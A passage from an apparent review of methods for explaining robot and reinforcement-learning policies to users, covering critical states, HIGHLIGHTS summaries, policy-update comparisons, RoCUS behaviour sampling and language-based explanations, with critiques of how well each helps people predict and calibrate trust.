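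Developers could fit a simple reward function to a network's behaviour and teach it to people. This would be reasonable if they first checked how often the function predicted the network's actions in new situations, and told people where its predictions were wrong. Otherwise people would expect the robot to act better than it does, and would start to trust it too much.

Regret also has a drawback as a measure. It reflects how much worse the robot would do if it acted as the person predicted, but not how a wrong prediction might harm the person. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. Someone who expects it to go left when it goes right has a regret of zero, but may be standing in its way. For people who share a space with a robot, a test should also measure how far the predicted path is from the real one.

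Researchers have begun to extend these methods. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a method that chooses demonstrations to suit the user's current beliefs, but its evaluation did not involve people. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) presents a way to summarise how a team of learned agents works together. In a study, 20 participants rated these summaries as slightly more complete than a simpler kind, but not significantly better in other ways. This is weak evidence that the summaries help people predict what the agents will do, because such ratings tracked understanding poorly in the delivery and skateboard tasks.

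Lee's thesis describes work by Qian and Unhelkar, who found that people learned best from a mixture of demonstrations that a program selected and ones that they asked for. This could suit a learned robot well, because people could ask about situations even if nobody had thought of them as features. For example, a nurse could ask to see what a robot arm does when a patient's hand is in the way.

Testing people is easier to apply to neural policies than the method for choosing demonstrations. A developer can record a VLA in a hundred situations, show people the start of each recording and ask what happens next, without knowing anything about the policy's reward. If the policy's actions are partly random, the developer can ask how many times out of ten it will succeed and compare the answers with repeated runs. If many people get the same situation wrong, its recording is an obvious candidate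 for the next lesson.

As in the highway study, the lessons could cover every type of behaviour, including the common failures, so that people don't assume the robot always does the one thing they saw. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another way to choose lessons, which is to show people short sequences around the states that matter most.

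## Showing users the states a driving policy treats as critical

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used numbers that a neural network already produces to find the moments that matter most in a robot's behaviour. In a simulated driving task, people who saw these moments were more inclined to take over from a worse policy than from a better one. But the method relies on the network's estimates of what matters, so it can miss dangers the network never learned about.

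### Two ways to define a critical state

A critical state is one where the choice of action matters a great deal, such as when the car in front of an autonomous car slams on its brakes. On an empty highway, it makes little difference whether the autonomous car speeds up slightly or drifts a little to the right. Huang and colleagues give two definitions of a critical state that a program can apply.

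One definition uses the policy's randomness. Many policies assign a probability to each possible action and then draw one. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads those probabilities:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$$

A policy that gives each of four actions a 25% chance has an entropy of 2 bits. One that gives a single action 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. Under this definition, a state is critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold $t$.

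This works only if the policy acts randomly when its choice doesn't matter. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives it no reason to, so it may pick the same action every time even on an empty road, and then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R_t + \alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right]$$

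Here $R_t$ is the reward at time $t$, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets the size of a bonus for randomness. A policy trained this way gives up the bonus only where acting randomly would reduce its reward by more than the bonus.

The other definition uses the value of each action. The researchers' training method also learns a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as it can. A state is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average one:

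$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Suppose a car can brake, accelerate, steer left or steer right, and the values of these actions are 10, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 2.5, so the gap is 7.5. If the values are 10, 9, 9 and 8, the average is 9 and the gap is only 1. Braking is the best action in both states and is worth 10 in both, but only in the first would a random choice be a disaster.

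Huang and colleagues preferred the value-based definition because it was more reliable in practice. A policy can sometimes earn the bonus for randomness without behaving randomly. For example, if a simulator limits the steering angle to 30 degrees and treats any larger command as 30, the policy can choose at random between commands of 40, 50 and 60 degrees, and the car will make the same hard turn each time. The entropy is high, so the entropy-based definition doesn't mark the state as critical, even though the car is swerving as sharply as it can.

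### Reducing 10,000 timesteps to ten examples

For the driving task, the researchers ran each policy for 10,000 timesteps and kept the 10% of states with the largest gaps. This left 1,000 states, many of them nearly identical, so they used a clustering program to sort them into ten groups by similarity. Users saw only the most critical state from each group and what the policy did there.

The program measured similarity using the output of the network's last hidden layer, a list of numbers the network computes just before it chooses an action. The developer therefore doesn't have to define what makes two traffic scenes alike. But different scenes may end up in the same group if the network doesn't distinguish between them. If it processes a cyclist and a parked car in the same way, the program might show the user only the parked car.

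### How a user should read the examples

The user compares the policy's critical states with the ones she would consider critical. Huang and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch. A false positive is a state that is critical for the policy but not for her, such as when the car brakes urgently although the next car is far away. A false negative is a state that she considers critical but the policy does not, such as a red light. In the third kind, the policy correctly treats a state as critical but takes the wrong action.

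Suppose a car's critical states are a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk, and the car stops at all three. One person might refuse to ride in it because it stops unnecessarily at an empty crosswalk. Another might accept the ride but watch for people crossing where there is no crosswalk, because none of the examples show it stopping for them.

If the user does decide to ride, the researchers argue that every situation on the road falls into one of three cases:

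| Critical for the user? | Critical for the policy? | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Leave the car alone, because any action is acceptable |
| Yes | Yes | Leave the car alone, because she has seen and approved what it does |
| Yes | No | Take control |

Without the examples, she would know that a situation was dangerous but not whether the car was prepared for it.

The argument's conclusion is too strong. The user has approved the car's behaviour in ten scenes and has to assume that it will behave the same way in similar ones, which a neural network doesn't guarantee. A small gap between action values also doesn't mean that the car will do the wrong thing. The policy may pick the right action while underestimating how bad the others are, and then the user doesn't need to take control.

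### Pong with planted mistakes

The researchers first tested how people respond to each kind of mismatch. They recruited 72 people online and used Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to hit a ball past the other. Participants looked at six game positions and said in which ones the choice of action was critical. They agreed on two, both with the ball close to the policy's paddle. Five groups then saw sets of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand, each set with at most one mistake. A sixth group read only that "this policy wins in 95% of cases". Finally, everyone said whether they would take control in each of the six positions.

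People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and were more likely to think it needed their help than people who saw a set with no mistakes (p < 0.0001 for each). False positives and false negatives made no significant difference to any of these ratings. People who saw them seemed somewhat more inclined to take control in the two critical positions, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

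This result is worrying for the method, because users need to spot missing critical states to know when to take over. In the false-negative set, the researchers had left out the paddle moving up to meet a ball, which suggested that the policy would miss balls from that direction. Participants had just agreed that such a position was critical, but its absence did not significantly lower their trust. The researchers suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. The groups also averaged only 12 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

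Many people also chose to take control when they didn't need to. Almost half of those who saw the set with no mistakes said they would step in at a critical position, although they had seen the policy do the right thing in a very similar one. According to the three-case argument, they should have let the policy keep driving.

### Telling two driving policies apart

In the main study, Huang and colleagues trained two neural networks as policies for steering a simulated car past slower traffic on a highway. Policy A trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 timesteps on average, while policy B trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640. Many of these crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. Although the crash rates were similar, B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A handled well.

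Sixty people took part, divided into three groups. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, including two false positives for B. Another saw how each policy acted in randomly chosen states, and the third watched each policy drive for a minute. Participants then looked at nine traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they were to take control from each policy.

Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). They also tended to say that they trusted A more, but the only significant difference in their ratings was that they agreed more with A's critical states than with B's (p = 0.01). People who had watched a minute of driving favored A less consistently, and those who had seen random states rated the two policies about the same.

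It is encouraging that ten still examples were better than a minute of driving at revealing a difference that barely showed in the crash rates. But the participants rated hypothetical takeovers on a five-point scale, whereas drivers in many of the Tesla crashes had only a few seconds to act.

People shown critical states were also less likely than the other two groups to take control from *either* policy. Huang and colleagues count this as building trust, but more trust is only appropriate where the policy is reliable. B gets two of the seven critical situations wrong, and people should have taken over in those two. The main analysis combined all seven, so it shows that people relied less on the worse policy, but not whether they took over at the right moments. A user who trusts a car slightly less overall could still fail to take over in a situation it can't handle.

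### What the examples leave out

Suppose a driving policy has never learned that hitting a cyclist is bad. When a cyclist appears, it will give similar values to braking, steering and carrying on. The method selects scenes where these values differ widely, so it won't select this one. The user will see ten scenes in which the policy reacts sensibly to cars, but won't see how it reacts to cyclists.

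In principle she could notice this, but a set of ten examples might contain no cyclist for several reasons. The policy may ignore cyclists, the 10,000 timesteps may have included none, or the clustering program may have grouped them with something else. Only the first is a fault in the policy, and the user can't tell which applies. A developer could help by listing what appeared in the simulation. The user would then at least know, for example, that the car had met 50 cyclists and that none of those encounters counted as critical.

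Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies heavily on the user, who has to know the task well and work out which other states the policy would treat as critical. They suggest modelling how people generalise and adding examples to correct their mistakes, much as the teaching studies choose demonstrations based on what a learner would infer. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cautions that developers need to choose their model of people carefully.

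The researchers suspect that people shouldn't trust a policy that performs well but has strange critical states, because it has probably not learned the task properly and will fail in unfamiliar situations. That seems reasonable, but neither study tested it.

### Short clips of Pac-Man

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed a similar method in the same year, but showed people short video clips instead of single states. They reasoned that one second of a self-driving car tells a viewer very little without what comes before and after. Their program ran a policy through 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 timesteps, each built around an important state. They measured importance as the gap between the best action and the worst:

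$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The choice between the worst action and the average one can change which states get selected:

| Action values | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 10, 9, 9, 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 10, 10, 10, 0 | 2.5 | 10 |

In the last row, the state gets the highest possible score on Amir and Amir's measure because one of the four actions is terrible, even though the other three are equally good. This causes little trouble in Pac-Man, where there are at most four moves. A car can almost always do something terrible, such as swerving off the road, so nearly every moment of a drive could look important. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense when there are many possible actions.

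The most important moments in a game may be very similar. Amir and Amir therefore built a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps whichever is more important. A less important clip can then stay in the summary if it shows something different.

The clips showed players of three skill levels, produced by training the same program for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. Participants watched summaries of two players and chose one to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better one. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of a game. The opening clips misled participants, apparently because the best player took more risks early on and looked reckless.

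In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again helped participants more than random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped more than the original version when the two players were closest in skill. Participants often explained that they had seen the weaker player get caught by a ghost, so clips of failures seem to have been especially useful.

These results are stronger than those of the driving study, but choosing the better of two players is easier than predicting what either will do next. Amir and Amir suggest measuring prediction in future studies. They also found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In one comparison in the first experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. The researchers suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

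Amir and Amir point out that a poorly trained player may misjudge which states are important because its action values are less accurate. They suggest this as one possible reason why people did not clearly prefer HIGHLIGHTS summaries for the two weaker players. If they are right, the method works worst for the policies that people most need to be warned about. As one remedy, they propose combining the judgements of several different players.

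A summary of dramatic moments can also mislead people about how often such moments occur. Some participants justified their choice by pointing to a single event, and Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. For example, a passenger who sees ten near-collisions should know whether they happened over an hour of driving or a year.

### Comparing a policy with its update

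Summaries of two policies may look alike even when one policy is much better. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that this can happen if both act similarly in the states HIGHLIGHTS selects but differ elsewhere. A developer can instead compare the policies by looking for situations in which they behave differently, which is especially useful after a software update.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this on 280 people. Participants watched a simulated agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its moves. The program then switched to whichever of several pre-trained policies best matched the corrections. Most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the update. They did this five times. One group watched both policies on the board where they had just corrected the agent, another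 on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

When an update made the agent worse across the full set of 18 boards, people who saw the board with the biggest difference judged the update correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the original board were right only 42.0% of the time, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm. Their mistake is understandable, since an update can improve the agent on one board while making it worse on most others. They were better than the biggest-difference group at judging whether the agent had improved on the original board.

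Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations did not differ significantly between the groups. People who had seen the original board even rated the demonstrations higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. Ratings were also a poor guide in the teaching studies.

Solomon and colleagues chose the board using the true score rather than the policies' own estimates, so a policy's failure to learn about lava would still show. This avoids the main weakness of critical states, but it is possible only when the developer can score behaviour correctly, which is easy in a game and hard on a public road. Showing only the board with the biggest difference can also mislead users. If an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on the 18th, it is better on average, but users will see only the board where it is worse. They might be wrong to reject the update for a delivery robot,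 but one very bad situation may be reason enough to reject it for a car.

### Written summaries

A language model can also describe a policy in words. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 runs of a simulated agent into step-by-step text and had a language model summarise the agent's habits. One agent could see only the squares close to it, and its summary described it as moving forward until it met an obstacle and then turning. Because the language model's input covers whole runs, its summaries can include habits that never show up as large gaps in value.

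Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked the summaries against videos of the agents. The summaries scored 0.82 out of 1 for accuracy, with each partly correct point counted as half. Some points were wrong or unsupported, including a claim that one agent frequently checked for walls, which none of the students who reviewed it accepted.

In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Participants were then asked to identify which of three videos showed the agent that a summary described. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two on any of the three questions. On one question, people who had read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. The fluent description seems to have made them feel better informed.

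### When the robot leaves familiar ground

All of these summaries come from situations the policy has met, and a robot may behave quite differently in others. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that always starts in the top-left room of a small building during training. Once it has learned the way to its goal, it takes almost the same route every time. If it later starts in the top-right room, no selection of clips from its training can show users what it will do there.

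One approach is to pause the agent partway through a run and let a separate exploration program steer it somewhere unusual. The agent then takes over again, and users watch what it does. They see only situations the agent could actually reach, which would not be true if the developer placed the agent at random.

Frost and colleagues compared these videos with critical states and with random runs. Online participants watched ten videos of one kind, then did two tasks about the agent in a room where it performed poorly. In one they chose which of three videos showed what it would do next, and in the other they predicted whether it would reach its goal. Participants who watched the new videos did better than the others on only one of the two tasks. The researchers also wrote the exploration program by hand to cover the whole grid, which would be impossible for a city.

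*Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, concluded that critical states help people understand a policy faster when there are many possible situations, while exploratory states are more effective when the robot will work in conditions unlike its training. A company that trained a car in dry weather and wants to sell it in Norway would therefore need to show buyers how it drives on ice, whether or not the network treats ice as critical.

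### Finding critical states for a robot arm

Many robot arms now run policies trained by imitation, which usually don't include action values. A developer could use entropy instead, but in an imitation policy entropy partly reflects how much the demonstrators varied. If they all happened to lift a can along the same path through empty space, the policy would have low entropy there even though the choice of path didn't matter.

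The developer could instead use simulation to measure directly how much the choice of action matters in a state. Suppose the gripper is just above a can. The developer makes the arm take each of four different movements, lets the policy control it from there, and repeats this 20 times per movement. If the arm then shelves the can 18, 2, 1 and 3 times, the best movement beats the average by 12 successes out of 20, so the state is critical. This result depends on what happened to the can rather than on the network's learned values. The method takes a lot of computation, since testing 1,000 states would require 80,000 rollouts, and its results are only as accurate as the simulator. But it could reveal critical states that the policy's own outputs do not identify.

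## Finding and describing the situations that produce a given behaviour

Someone about to work beside a robot arm may want to know when it will jerk or pass close to their hand. They won't necessarily learn this from critical states, because an arm can jerk in states where the choice of action hardly affects its success. Two other methods start from a behaviour. One uses simulation to sample the situations that produce it, and the other describes those situations in a sentence.

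### Sampling situations by what the robot does in them

In *RoCUS* (2020), Zhou, Booth and colleagues ask the user for a prior and a behaviour measure. The prior, $P(s)$, is the probability of meeting each situation $s$ where the robot will work, such as each arrangement of obstacles. The behaviour measure, $b$, turns one run of the robot into a number. Many of the researchers' measures are averages along the robot's path $\xi$:

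$$b = \frac{1}{\|\xi\|}\int_\xi V(x)\,d\ell$$

Here $\|\xi\|$ is the length of the path and $V(x)$ is some quantity at each point on it, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Other choices of $V$ give measures of jerkiness, speed or legibility. Designers rarely optimise a robot for all of these, so some of its behaviour is unintended.

Suppose the user wants to see when the robot travels in a straight line, so the target value $b^*$ for its deviation is 0. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each situation, given that the deviation is exactly 0. But almost no situation matches exactly, so this probability is zero nearly everywhere, and a program searching for a match gets no hint about where to look. The researchers therefore accept near misses and score each situation by

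$$P(s)\,\exp\left(-\frac{(b(s)-b^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $b(s)$ is the measure for the robot's run in $s$. A situation scores well if it is common and the robot's behaviour in it is close to the target. Dividing the scores by their total would turn them into a probability distribution, called the relaxed posterior.

The tolerance $\sigma$ sets how close a run must come to the target behaviour. The user sets $\sigma$ indirectly by choosing $\alpha$, roughly the share of ordinary runs that should count as showing the behaviour. The program runs the robot in situations drawn from the prior and sets $\sigma$ so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the results fall within $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$ of the target. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the samples will roughly resemble the 5% of ordinary runs closest to the target, whether the user measures distance in metres or centimetres.

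Sometimes the user wants to see as much of the behaviour as possible, so there is no target value. The program then calculates $b_0$, the number of standard deviations a run is above the average, converts it to $\beta = 1/(1+e^{-b_0})$ and aims for $\beta = 1$. An average run has a $\beta$ of 0.5, and a run two standard deviations above average has a $\beta$ of 0.88.

The idea of accepting near misses comes from *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a method for finding images that make a classifier respond in a chosen way. One such image contained only cylinders and cubes, but the classifier was 97.1% confident that it contained a sphere. When the researchers removed a small red cylinder, the classifier's confidence fell to 0.1%. They found few such examples among the usual test images, and most of those were labelling errors.

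RoCUS draws its samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which in its simplest form works like this:

1. Pick a random situation, run the robot in it and calculate the score.
2. Change the situation slightly, for instance by nudging each obstacle, and run the robot again.
3. Divide the new score by the old one. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the new situation. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
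4. Record the current situation, even if it is the same as before, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the target is 0, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and the robot's deviation is 0.2 in the current situation and 0.1 in the new one. The exponential part of the score is then about 4.5 times as large in the new situation. If the two situations are equally common, the program moves to the new one. If the new situation is a fifth as common, its score is about 0.9 times the current one, so the program moves about 90% of the time. Over many rounds, the program visits each situation in proportion to that situation's score.

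The researchers collected 10,000 samples per search and threw away the first 5,000 because they might still have depended on the random starting point. A search took one to three hours on an ordinary computer with a graphics card.

If the controller uses random numbers to choose its actions, the program treats them as part of the situation and nudges them too. In principle this would work for a flow-matching VLA, though its list of random numbers could be long and therefore slow to explore. A user working beside the robot also can't see those numbers, so only the visible part of each sampled situation would help them predict what the robot will do.

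### Typical cases and worst cases

Engineers often test a robot by searching for the situation in which it fails most badly. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) points out that such searches tend to settle on one kind of failure. Adaptive Stress Testing, which looks for the most likely failure instead of the worst one, has the same tendency.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that swerves very badly when it meets a farm animal at 60 mph. Knowing this is of little use to someone who will ride in the car only in New York City. Suppose pedestrians step into the road there 1,000 times as often as farm animals do, but the car swerves less badly for them, so the exponential part of the score is only 30% as large. The sampler will then produce about 300 pedestrians for every farm animal, while a search for the worst swerve will return the farm animal.

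A developer could instead run the robot in many random situations and keep the most extreme runs. When the researchers tried this, the outcome depended heavily on the total number of runs. The selected runs barely showed the pattern that RoCUS had found if the total was too small, and they were all close to the extreme and lacked variety if it was too large. This approach also discards most of the runs and treats all those above the cut-off as equally important.

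Sampling can help engineers fix failures too. In simulated problems that included planning paths for several robots, *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) found that sampling predicted failures better than worst-case optimisation and led to more robust designs. A worst-case search is still useful for finding rare disasters. If a car often brakes slightly late, but brakes much too late in one situation in a million, nearly all samples of late braking will be mild cases. Those may be enough for a passenger, but an engineer deciding whether to release the car also needs to know about the severe case.

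### What the samples revealed

Zhou and colleagues tested RoCUS on two simulated tasks, each with three controllers. In the navigation task, a point-sized robot crossed a square arena with randomly placed obstacles. In the reaching task, an arm with seven joints reached for a target beneath a T-shaped divider on a table. Both tasks had these two hand-designed controllers:

- a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which tries random positions until it has connected a path to the goal
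- a dynamical system, which heads straight for the goal and uses a formula to bend its path around obstacles

The third controller was a neural network, trained by imitating smoothed RRT paths for navigation and by reinforcement learning for reaching.

The samples did show the requested behaviours. The table gives the average measure in ordinary runs, followed by the average in the samples:

| Behaviour requested | Dynamical system | Neural network | RRT |
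|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: little deviation from a straight line | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Navigation: small distance to obstacles | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
| Navigation: large distance to obstacles | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |
| Reaching: little movement of the hand | 0.934 → 0.623 | 0.958 → 0.691 | 3.741 → 1.192 |

In the first row, the network changed much less than the other two. Even the samples chosen for straightness deviated more than the dynamical system did in ordinary runs.

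The paths showed two tendencies that would matter to someone deciding where to stand. First, the network mostly went around the left side. The researchers restarted the sampler many times and kept finding the same asymmetry. Nothing in the network's design favoured the left, so they attributed the bias to chance in the training data or the training process. Second, the sampled obstacles were very close to the network's path, because the smoothing step had pulled the demonstrated paths tightly around obstacles.

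The dynamical system kept steering around an obstacle after passing it, so its straightest paths tended to have obstacles at both ends, where this effect helped keep the robot on course.

In the reaching task, the dynamical system succeeded less than 15% of the time, compared with 100% when the researchers simulated only the hand. They used RoCUS to sample the targets that the hand ended up closest to, and all of them were on the left. The controller kept the hand clear of the divider but ignored the rest of the arm, so the forearm or elbow could get stuck on the divider's edge when the target was on the right.

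Zhou and colleagues fixed this by increasing the clearance around the edges from 10 cm to 20 cm, which kept the hand, and with it the whole arm, further away. New samples included targets on both sides. They report that the success rate improved drastically but don't give the new figure.

This is a useful repair, but it doesn't show that posterior sampling was necessary. If the arm succeeds in 10% of runs and only on the left, an engineer who plots 200 random runs will see about 20 successes, all on that side. Posterior sampling helps more when the behaviour is so rare that random runs hardly ever show it. The repaired controller also wasn't learned. The researchers explained the navigation network's bias to the left but did not correct it.

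The researchers also measured legibility, which matters to people nearby. They counted a movement as illegible if the hand strayed towards the wrong side of the divider. The reaching network made no illegible movements across 2,000 targets, while the RRT arm often did.

### Choosing what to measure and where to look

A poorly chosen measure can hide the danger that the user is worried about. Suppose that in one run a robot stays 1 metre from the nearest obstacle for 9 metres, then passes within 5 cm of obstacles for the last metre. Its average clearance is about 0.9 metres. In a second run, it stays 0.5 metres away throughout. A search for low average clearance would return the second run rather than the first, although the first includes a near miss. RoCUS accepts custom measures, so the user could search for the smallest distance instead, but they would have to notice the problem first.

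The program also searches only for behaviours that someone has thought to measure. A researcher who looks at the samples can still notice others by accident, as one did when a search for straight paths exposed the bias to the left.

The prior causes similar difficulties. Because it is separate from the training data, a developer can set it to match the place where the robot will work, and may uncover failures that the training conditions never produced. But the obstacles in these experiments were placed at random, while objects in real kitchens and warehouses follow regular patterns. If the prior leaves out glass tables, sampling will not show what the robot does near one. And if the adults who designed the test made children too rare in the prior, users will misjudge which situations are typical.

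Zhou and colleagues suggest that the method could also run on a real arm. But at 30 seconds per run, 10,000 runs would take about 83 hours, so a simulator is much more practical if it matches the real arm closely enough. *RoboLab* (2026) applies a related calculation to general-purpose robot policies in simulation to estimate which scene settings are associated with success.

RoCUS is currently a tool for engineers, because the user has to write the behaviour as a formula and interpret plots of paths and obstacles. Zhou and colleagues claim that it helps people form better mental models, but their evidence is their own analysis of the controllers, and they didn't test anyone's predictions. They leave an end-user interface, ideally one that needs little programming, to future work. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) comes closer to such an interface with ASQ-IT,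 a system for searching an agent's recorded runs with queries. It reports two studies set on a simulated highway, one of which tested whether laypeople could understand and use the queries.

### Answering "When do you stop?" in words

Someone on a factory floor may have no time to study plots. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a way for a robot to answer questions in ordinary sentences. A person can ask when the robot does something, why it didn't do something, or what it does under certain conditions.

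The program records the robot's states and actions as the controller runs. Programmers give it a set of predicates, which are yes/no tests with a phrase attached, such as "a person is within reach". To answer a question about when the robot takes a certain action, the program collects the recorded states in which the robot took that action and checks which predicates were true in each. It then looks for a short logical expression that is true in those states and false in the others, and uses the phrases to turn the expression into a sentence.

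Suppose a shelf-stocking arm has three predicates, and its recordings show the following:

| Person within reach | Holding a can | Shelf full | Arm stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |

Describing the five kinds of stop separately would take fifteen conditions. But when a person is within reach, the arm stops whatever the other two answers are, so the first four rows shrink to one condition. When the arm is holding a can and the shelf is full, it stops whether or not a person is there. Writing $P$, $H$ and $F$ for the three predicates, the whole table becomes

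$$P \lor (H \land F)$$

or "I stop when a person is within reach, or when I am holding a can and the shelf is full." If someone asks why the arm didn't stop just now, the program can compare the current state with this rule and answer that nobody was within reach and the shelf had space.

The answer is only as complete as the recordings. Suppose the arm never met the third row, in which a person stands by a full shelf while the gripper is empty. If the program assumes that the arm would stop there, it gives the same short answer as before, which now includes an untested claim about how the arm behaves around people. If it assumes that the arm wouldn't stop, the shortest expression becomes $(P \land \lnot F) \lor (H \land F)$. This fits the recordings but suggests that an arm with an empty gripper ignores people who stand by a full shelf. The program should therefore report that this case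 was never recorded. With 20 predicates there are more than a million combinations, so most of them would be missing from the recordings.

The vocabulary matters just as much. If the arm also stopped when a shiny label dazzled its camera, it would sometimes stop and sometimes carry on in the sixth row, and no expression made from these three predicates could separate the two cases. The program needs a predicate for glare, but programmers will add one only if they suspect glare matters. Somebody also has to define "stopping" for a VLA, whose small movements have no names.

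Hayes and Shah designed their method for people who work with robots, and they demonstrated it on several kinds of controller, including one trained by deep reinforcement learning. But they didn't test experimentally whether the answers helped people predict a robot's behaviour.

Later studies have asked people to rate explanations from similar systems. In *Why?* (2021), participants rated pictures that answered "why", "why not" and "when" questions as much easier to understand than text explanations. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, people gave higher ratings to answers about teams of agents when the answers included how the agents' tasks depended on one another and how uncertain the outcome was. Neither result measures how well people could predict what the agents would do.

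### Descriptions written by language models

Language models can make explanations sound more natural, but they may invent reasons. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, limit this risk by first training a decision tree to copy the agent's behaviour. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple tests. To explain an action, the program gives the language model the tests that led the tree to that action.

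The agents were a medic and an engineer searching a simulated building for victims. Some cleared rubble as soon as they found it, and others explored every room first. At certain moments both strategies lead to the same move, so the researchers could check whether the language model, GPT-4, was guessing. When the agent in these cases was exploring, GPT-4 identified its strategy 90% of the time if given the tests from the tree, but never if given only a description of the scene or examples of the agent's past moves. Without the tests, its answer was that the agent was there to clear rubble, which a person might also assume.

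The researchers then asked 29 participants to predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction with the tree-based explanations were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with explanations based on past moves, and 18 times as high as with a template that put the tests into words. These ratios imply that the last two kinds of explanation left people worse at predicting than no explanation did, though the researchers didn't test that comparison. If so, an accurate list of conditions can make predictions worse when it is hard to read. Hayes and Shah's compressed sentences may well do better than this template, since they are much shorter.

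Both kinds of explanation were fluent, and participants showed no significant preference for the tree-based ones over those based on past moves, which led to much worse predictions. Some realised that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it might have been true of another agent. Participants also couldn't reliably spot invented facts.

This is better evidence than most verbal methods have, because the researchers measured predictions. But the participants were university students, and the researchers knew the right answers only because the agents followed hand-written strategies. The decision tree needs a structured description of the scene and can't work from camera images. It explains one action at a time, so a user would have to read many explanations to learn when the agent generally takes a given action.

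In one of the summaries that Admoni and colleagues generated with a language model, an agent that had to dodge moving balls was described as sometimes taking needlessly long routes when the balls were close together. Nobody had asked about this behaviour. But the experts who checked the summaries gave this one the lowest accuracy score, 0.77 out of 1. The method also depends on a program that captions every observation, so the summaries can't cover anything the captions omit.

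*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) starts from video of real or simulated failures, so it doesn't need a list of predicates. One model uses frames from before and after each failure to generate a possible cause. Another groups these causes, names each group, counts how often it occurs, and flags failures that fit none of the groups. For kitchen robots, the groups included failed grasps and drops, poor plans, and mistakes about what was in the scene.

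The suggested causes agreed with experts' explanations for 76% of simulated failures but only 57% of real ones, according to a language model used as a judge. At that rate, many of the real failures could end up in the wrong group, and a tidy set of group names would make the errors hard to see. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) instead uses a program to analyse features of a VLA policy's internal activity, and a language model then writes a note about the failure.

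Grouping failures could help engineers choose which behaviours to search for with RoCUS. If the logs show that an arm often drops cans, an engineer could write a measure for dropping and sample situations that cause it, including ones that haven't come up yet. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their method in this way when a robot does something odd after deployment. But this approach would miss any behaviour that nobody recorded as a failure. If an arm swings past a worker's face and then shelves the can perfectly, the run will be logged as a success, even though the worker will remember the swing.

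## Measuring which changes of scene make a robot policy fail

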